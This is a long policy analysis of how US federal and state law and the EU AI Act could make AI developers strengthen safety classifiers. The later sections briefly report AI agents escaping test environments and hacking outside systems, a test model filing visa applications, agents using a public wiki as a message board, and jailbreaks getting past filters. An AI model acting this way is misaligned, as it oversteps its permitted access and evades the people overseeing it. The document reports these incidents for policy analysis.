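In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for the opposite purpose. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. He warned that he might invoke the Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

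Contracts are the easiest way for a government to specify a filter, because a buyer can ask for almost anything, including an error rate. But the terms normally apply only to what the government buys, and the Pentagon has used its contracts to loosen limits. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic offers national-security customers, already had weaker filtering than the public version. Its monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

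Government users have reasons to want looser filters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The agency studies dangerous diseases, so its legitimate questions are likely to resemble those a biology classifier is meant to stop.

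### Voluntary testing and staged releases

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directs agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also volunteer to choose those partners with the government. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials wanted 14.

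The order does not mention classifiers or set any standard for safeguards. It also states that nothing in the section on these models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. That wording did not protect Anthropic, because it applies only to that section and does not limit the Commerce Department's powers under export law.

The government had other voluntary arrangements. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, another developer announced that it had shown the government its next models and would release them first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" towards broader availability.

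Testing and delay could both lead to a better classifier, because CAISI might find a weakness before the public can use the model, and a delayed release gives the developer time to fix it. A developer can legally refuse a request, but one deciding whether to refuse in late June had just seen the government force Anthropic's best models offline. An informal request also gives a court much less to review than a formal order does.

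### The October directive

In October the task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behaviour" by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the directive came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

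The directive probably has no legal force of its own, although it sounds like an order to repair safeguards. A White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies without a statute, and the reporting on the directive mentions none. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes the directive as mandatory but adds that the administration had specified no penalties or enforcement process. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

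Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force later urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This incentive would make little sense if the government could already punish companies for not reporting.

It is also unclear how far the directive covers classifiers. An AI agent that applies for visas during a test is a different problem from a user who gets a forbidden answer out of a chatbot. But the planned reporting system is supposed to cover jailbreaks, so companies may have to tell the government when someone gets past a filter. They would still have no standard for how well the repaired filter must work.

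The directive built on an accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed in September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary.

### Would a filtering order violate the First Amendment?

Even with a suitable statute, the government would face a First Amendment objection, because an order to filter more would make a company withhold answers that it wants to give and its users want to read. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. A developer could argue that its choices about what a model may answer are protected too. The order would also single out particular subjects and block answers before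 anyone had read them, and courts are especially suspicious of both.

The government would first argue that it may restrict the speech the filter blocks. The First Amendment does not protect speech that is part of committing a crime, and courts have allowed some restrictions on speech that gives practical help to dangerous people. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. Working attack code is even easier to regulate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that code is speech but that the government may regulate what it does, and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

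Courts also have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That ruling may be of limited help to the government, because users have a right to receive information even if the model has no right to provide it.

The outcome is likely to depend on false positives, because courts usually ask whether a restriction blocks much more speech than it needs to. An order covering only working exploits or instructions for making a pathogen would probably be upheld, but one requiring a wide safety margin around all of biology would be much harder to defend, since most of what it blocked would be lawful and useful. In the illustrative service described earlier, the stricter setting wrongly blocked 45,000 more exchanges to catch four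 more harmful ones. A company challenging an order would emphasize a figure like that.

Officials cannot avoid the problem by making threats instead of orders. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade companies, so the legality of a request to tighten a filter would depend on whether it came with a threat.

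### What the Pentagon rulings add

Anthropic refused Hegseth's ultimatum, and the government retaliated. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Two federal courts have since ruled on parts of these measures and reached different results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards. She accepted that the Pentagon was free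 to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a case about a separate designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. That designation kept Claude out of the Pentagon's own information systems, including when contractors used it there. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes, a point AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* had made about their earlier rulings. The measures they reviewed also differed greatly in breadth.

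Neither case involved a government demand for a stricter filter. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits, and those limits were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. But Lin's reasoning would also apply if the government demanded stricter limits. An agency would be fairly safe from a retaliation claim if it documented a failed test before demanding a better classifier and gave the company time to respond. It would be more exposed if it acted within hours, without published findings, against a company its officials had been attacking in public. Hegseth celebrated the June export order by writing that "every passing day proves" he was right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Anthropic could have used that statement as evidence of a retaliatory motive, but it would still have had to show that the motive affected the Commerce Department's decision.

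The appeals court's ruling gives officials more leverage over AI developers. If judges defer to the Pentagon about which suppliers it can trust, the Pentagon can threaten to exclude a developer from defence work over almost any disagreement about safeguards. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

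## What do state laws and the bills in Congress require?

State laws on the most powerful AI models let officials hold a developer to its published safety promises. Under these laws, officials could make a company run the classifier it said it would run, but could not demand a better one. California's law on companion chatbots goes further by requiring operators to prevent particular kinds of content. Three bills in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, and so give it a way to insist on better filters, but none is law.

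### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outsiders to check that its measures work. A company that relies on classifiers to stop people getting help with weapons would probably have to describe those classifiers in some form, but the statute doesn't set a minimum for how well they must work.

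The state attorney general can sue a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that its biology classifier will catch 95% of a fixed set of attacks, but the classifier catches only 80%. The attorney general could sue over the gap. The company could then improve the classifier, or it could lower the promised rate as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. If the company had promised only "appropriate" classifiers, the attorney general would have had little to sue over, so the law gives developers a reason to make vague promises.

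SB 53 also covers only filters related to catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, so biology classifiers are relevant. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who asks a chatbot for an exploit and then uses it is supervising the attack, so the law mostly doesn't cover the cybersecurity filter that officials and Anthropic fought over in June 2026.

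The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the other source is also an AI model. This exception would therefore not have covered flaws just because weaker models also found them, which was Anthropic's best argument about Fable 5. It might have covered the flaws that were already public.

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but officials would rarely learn from these reports that a classifier had failed. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the state definitions of such an incident require actual harm, while the one in an early federal draft did not. A researcher who gets past a classifier and tells the company has harmed nobody, so the state definitions would not cover that failure.

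New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to write, follow and publish a framework, and to report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have given officials more power. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so the attorney general could have argued that a weak classifier made a model illegal to release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

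Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could discover that a classifier performs worse than the company promised, which a state official could not learn from reading the company's published framework. But a company can pass an audit of whether it follows its own framework by keeping a weak promise. A federal equivalent may also take effect before the Illinois audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

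AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach. The approach is appealing because legislatures did not have to set an error rate in 2025 for models and attacks that did not yet exist, but it lets the developer choose the standard.

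### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators may not let these chatbots talk to people without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

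Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation and for an injunction, a court order to change the conduct. A judge could therefore order an operator to tighten its filter, which no official can do under the frontier laws of California or New York. But SB 243 doesn't set a minimum share of harmful answers that a filter must catch, so an operator whose filter misses one in ten would find out whether its measures were reasonable only after an injured person sued.

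Legislators probably found it easier to require a safeguard against self-harm because few people think a chatbot should encourage a child to self-harm, whereas a request to find flaws in code can serve either defense or attack. A self-harm filter can still be too strict. If it ended every conversation that mentioned suicide, it would cut off people looking for help, though the duty to refer them to a crisis service makes that mistake less harmful.

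Some members of Congress want similar rules nationally. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, a bill that would require design guardrails and parental settings on chatbots. It is separate from the similarly named SAFE AI Act, which deals with frontier models.

### Three federal proposals

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models.

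| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standard | A regulator, which must approve the model before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
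| Likeliest way to get a stricter filter | Block a model as too dangerous | Withhold approval | Write the requirement into the standards |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to giving the government direct power over classifiers. If the government can set safety standards that a model must meet, it could set a maximum miss rate and a limit on false positives for a biology classifier. Evaluators would test models both before the company used them internally and before public release, so they could find a weak classifier early. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

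Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the standards would start to apply in September 2028. By comparison, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these as powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During the 18 months, officials could therefore stop a model over its filter without any published standard for the filter, as in June 2026, but under a statute written for the purpose.

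The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own. It applies less clearly when a user gets past a classifier and commits a crime with the model's answer, because the user takes the harmful action. If courts read the rule that way, it would give developers more reason to restrain their agents than to filter requests.

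Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing regime, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The regulator could hold out for a better classifier, as the Commerce Department did in June, but it would do so before release, so no existing users would be cut off. Approval before release is less useful when someone finds a weakness after launch, as Amazon's researchers did two days after one release. Officials would then need the bill's power to block dangerous models.

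The FRONTIER Act would give officials the weakest grounds to act. Because it has no binding standard, they would have to show that the model was dangerous, not just that a classifier had failed a required test. The version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July defined catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as California, 50 casualties and $1 billion (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). But it listed cyber threats alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones among the things a model might help someone develop or release, so it was better suited than SB 53 to a case like Fable 5.

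FAI, a think tank that supported the July bill, emphasised that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment. ARI, an advocacy group, objected that the bill let the developer decide whether to release a seriously threatening model. Both can be right if the developer decides whether to release the model and the Secretary can step in afterwards. In that case, public use would test the model's classifier before the government could act on it.

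A developer could normally challenge an order under any of the three in federal court as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence, unless the final text ruled this out. Jacobs's office promises "strong government oversight and due process" in the SAFE AI Act. Even ordinary judicial review would be a large change from export controls, which Congress has mostly exempted from such challenges. An agency that expects judicial review is more likely to record which test the classifier failed.

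None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but the three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act.

### What Anthropic proposed

In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and was showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models. The evaluators would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

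Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Amazon's finding would almost certainly have fallen short, because it consisted of known and planted flaws and one demonstration of an exploit. Officials could not have kept Fable 5 offline on that evidence, and Anthropic would have been under less pressure to train a stricter classifier.

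Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. This fairly describes the blocking power. The defence is that a high threshold protects users and developers from an order based on a misunderstood test result, and Anthropic saw the June controls as such an order. A lower threshold for ordering a repair and a high one for a shutdown would meet both concerns, but the blocking rule that Politico described has only the high threshold.

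Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of these proposals concern how fast companies build models. Outside testing matters most for classifiers because testers could measure their error rates, but someone would still need the authority to act on the results.

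Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. His worry about cost is reasonable, because a licensing rule that required everyone to test as heavily as Anthropic tested Fable 5 would favor companies that can already afford it. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which supporters can take as a sign of real danger and Sacks as a sign that the largest companies want the same rules.

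The objection is weaker against laws that exempt small companies, as the state laws do with their $500 million thresholds. It also doesn't explain the SAFE AI Act, which would subject Anthropic to evaluators and liability too. Like Sacks, Hashim suspects Anthropic of self-interest, but for the opposite reason, that the October draft required too little of the company. Both suspicions are reasons to have someone other than the developers decide what a filter must achieve.

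### Federal override of state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but only Congress or a court can set them aside.

In 2026 the proposals became narrower:

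- In June, Trahan and Obernolte published a long draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers its temporary override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but so sweeping in its override that it would do more harm than good.
- In July, the FRONTIER Act kept only the part on frontier models and overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. ARI complained that this override had no end date and would start at once, years before the private auditors who were supposed to replace state oversight were ready.
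- In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic's October bill would also have overridden some state laws.
- By early December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

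The June draft's override would have removed fewer requirements for classifiers than its breadth suggests. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that it could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but would leave laws on companion chatbots alone. The frontier laws only make a developer keep its promises, while the companion chatbot law SB 243, which can force an operator to change its filter, would probably have survived. ARI was less confident about the July bill, warning that loose drafting could extend its override to laws protecting patients and consumers.

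The larger effect would be on laws that states have not passed yet. If Congress sets only a minimum standard, a state could require a biology classifier to meet a particular error rate, subject to the First Amendment. A developer could apply the stricter filter only to users in that state, but might find it simpler to apply it to everyone. Some users in other states would then also lose legitimate answers, even though their legislators had never voted for the rule.

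## What can the European Commission order?

The European Commission can require a company to reduce the risks of an AI model already in use, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. The EU's AI Act therefore comes closer to a direct power over classifiers than any frontier AI law in force in the United States. But the Act sets no error rate, and the Commission must evaluate a model before it can ask for better safeguards. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had questioned companies about their safeguards but had not publicly ordered any company to change them.

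### Which models and risks the Act covers

The Act's strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the most capable models, be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come either from the model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from others with an equivalent impact.

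The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give two examples of risks that matter for classifiers: making weapons easier to develop, and helping people find and exploit software flaws. The Act can therefore cover a chatbot that helps a criminal write an exploit, a case that California's SB 53 mostly leaves out.

A model falls into this group by default if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A business that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An order about a filter would therefore usually go to the original developer. PPC Land reports that the Commission must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules against models that were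 on the market before August 2025. The delay doesn't apply to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which both came out in 2026.

Article 55 requires these providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model. They must also test the model adversarially, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model from theft. The article does not mention classifiers, so a provider could in principle meet the duty without using them.

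### What the Code of Practice asks of filters

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission approved it in 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, safeguards should be robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, and releasing it first to vetted users.

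A company that signs also agrees to test whether its safeguards work as planned, how far people can get around them, and whether they are likely to become less effective. The tests should be more thorough when the company's case for releasing the model depends heavily on a particular safeguard. For example, if a company argues that a model with expert knowledge of viruses is safe because a classifier blocks dangerous questions, the company should test that classifier especially hard.

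The company reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Code sets no maximum miss rate, so each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk, much as developers in California write their own frameworks. But a vague promise protects a company less in the EU, because Article 55 requires it to mitigate the risk whatever it has promised.

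Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from the first formal requests that the AI Office expects companies to have done one or the other by now.

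Signing the Code doesn't make a company immune from enforcement. Under the Act, a company is presumed to comply only if it follows a European harmonised standard, a formal technical standard written at the Commission's request, and only for the duties that standard covers. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. That would probably help a company that kept its commitments, but one that had promised robust safeguards and never tested its classifier would struggle to justify a lower fine.

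### From questions to fines

The Commission publishes the current text of its main powers as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. They form a rough sequence:

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint outside experts to do so | Consultation with the AI Board of member states, and either inadequate information or a systemic risk to investigate |
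| 93 | Request mitigation measures | An Article 92 evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU |
| 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A judgement that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence, preliminary findings and a chance for the company to respond |

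A request under Article 93 is effectively an order, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's maximum for a violation.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting information, access to the model or a change to the safeguards. The Act makes this dialogue optional, although *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as the normal step before an Article 93 order. If the company offers during the dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

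Article 93 is oddly drafted because, on paper, the Commission needs less evidence to remove a model than to ask for a better filter. The Commission can tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and legal representatives, without evaluating the model. That clause leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. To enforce that duty, the Commission has to evaluate the model and find serious concern. The clause on withdrawing a model doesn't mention an evaluation.

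The Commission would find this gap difficult to use in practice, because EU law requires it to go no further than necessary, and a company could argue in court that a new classifier would have solved the problem. The gap still gives the Commission some leverage, because a company negotiating over its filter knows that withdrawal is possible.

### If a biology filter turned out to be weak

Suppose a university tests the biology classifier on a popular model and finds that it misses 30% of harmful requests, although the developer had reported 1%. Even with the university's paper as evidence, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model before it could request mitigation.

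The Commission could start by asking for the company's test results, its threshold and its false positive rate. Article 91 covers any information needed to assess compliance, and the company risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading. The AI Office could also investigate a systemic risk without requesting information first, because it doesn't have to show that the company's information was inadequate. One possible trigger for an investigation is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel needs at least a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the rules on EUR-Lex.

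The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when it evaluates a model, to demand access to the model's weights, its source code and everything the company's employees can reach. Evaluators could therefore test the model with and without its classifier. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because a company that could see the test attacks could train the classifier to block them and little else.

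A high miss rate alone would not justify an order, because the concern has to be about a systemic risk. The evaluators would need to show that what gets past the filter could contribute to large-scale harm. A 30% miss rate might not matter much if the model lacked the biological knowledge to help anyone make a weapon, or usually refused dangerous questions without the filter, but a much lower rate could justify an order if the model could guide a novice through the hard steps.

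The Act does not say whether the Commission could then require a particular classifier or only a result. "Mitigation measures" is broad enough to include a named technique, such as a second classifier on the model's answers. But an order for a result would be easier to defend in court, because the company could choose the least costly way to reach it. For example, the Commission could require the company to catch 95% of the attacks in a fixed test while wrongly blocking no more than 1% of ordinary biology questions. Articles 55 and 93 do not require a limit on wrongful blocking, but a company would have good reason to ask for one, since harm to legitimate research bears on whether an order goes too far.

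The most detailed requirements would probably come from the company itself. In the structured dialogue, it could offer to retrain the classifier, meet a stated error rate and retest every few months. Once the Commission made that offer binding, the company could not quietly loosen the classifier. The published terms that ended the US export controls in June contained no comparable commitment.

The ordinary route would probably take months. The Act sets no overall deadline, and the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in several weeks, so a cooperative company could finish retraining its classifier before the Commission was ready to order it.

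The implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. The Commission needs only a prima facie (first-sight) finding that the company has broken the Act. It can then keep the model off the market. It could perhaps also tell the company to lower the classifier's threshold until a better version was ready, though this would block more legitimate answers to biologists in the meantime.

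A company might challenge this emergency power. The regulation implements parts of the Act that let the Commission set "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards, but blocking a model seems to go beyond procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only speeds this up.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access to models, and how companies monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs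 pratiques de sécurité*). Monitoring is the topic most closely related to classifiers, because it can help a company notice when people get past its filter.

The best-known inquiry concerns AI agents rather than filters. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

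In a second round of questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies had replied by 24 November, but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not disclose the number of incidents (黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

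Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 measure or a fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, but access to a model is not a formal evaluation under the Act.

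Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agent incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to testing. An unnamed Commission official said that it can apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. Article 55 partly supports the official's view, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use.

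This dispute matters much less for classifiers. A filter on a public chatbot protects a model that is already on the market, so a company could not use the testing exemption to resist an order to improve the filter, even if the Commission lost the argument over the escaped agents.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers did. Holistic AI's *EU AI Act* counts 36 changed articles and six new ones, but the consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. The best-known change delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, by 12 to 16 months. According to Holistic AI's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the package did not roll back any duty already in force.

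The Omnibus also banned nudification apps and gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. National authorities supervise some exceptions, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains. The AI Office's larger role probably makes little difference to a filter against weapons or cyberattacks, because the company that provides the model already has the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

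### Criticism of the AI Office

Critics doubted from the start that the AI Office could act quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The EU added 38 people to the office's enforcement team at the end of July. More staff should help, but the process has still been slow so far. Virkkunen announced the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, and the second set of replies arrived almost six weeks later. By contrast, the US government forced Fable 5 offline about a day after officials heard about the jailbreak.

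Some of the delay comes from procedures that the US order lacked. The Commission gives a company a stated legal basis, a deadline, and a chance to respond before it is fined. The Commission also has to test the model before it can request mitigation, which might have settled whether Amazon's finding was serious. These protections justify a delay of a few weeks when a filter lets through simple exploits, but that delay would be dangerous if the filter were letting through usable instructions for a pathogen.

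The other main complaint is that the Commission depends on companies to report their own failures. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI filed a report about a later incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the company filed it. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

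In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a similar criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations. They also wanted the Commission to move from requesting information to evaluating models, imposing fines and, if necessary, removing models from the market.

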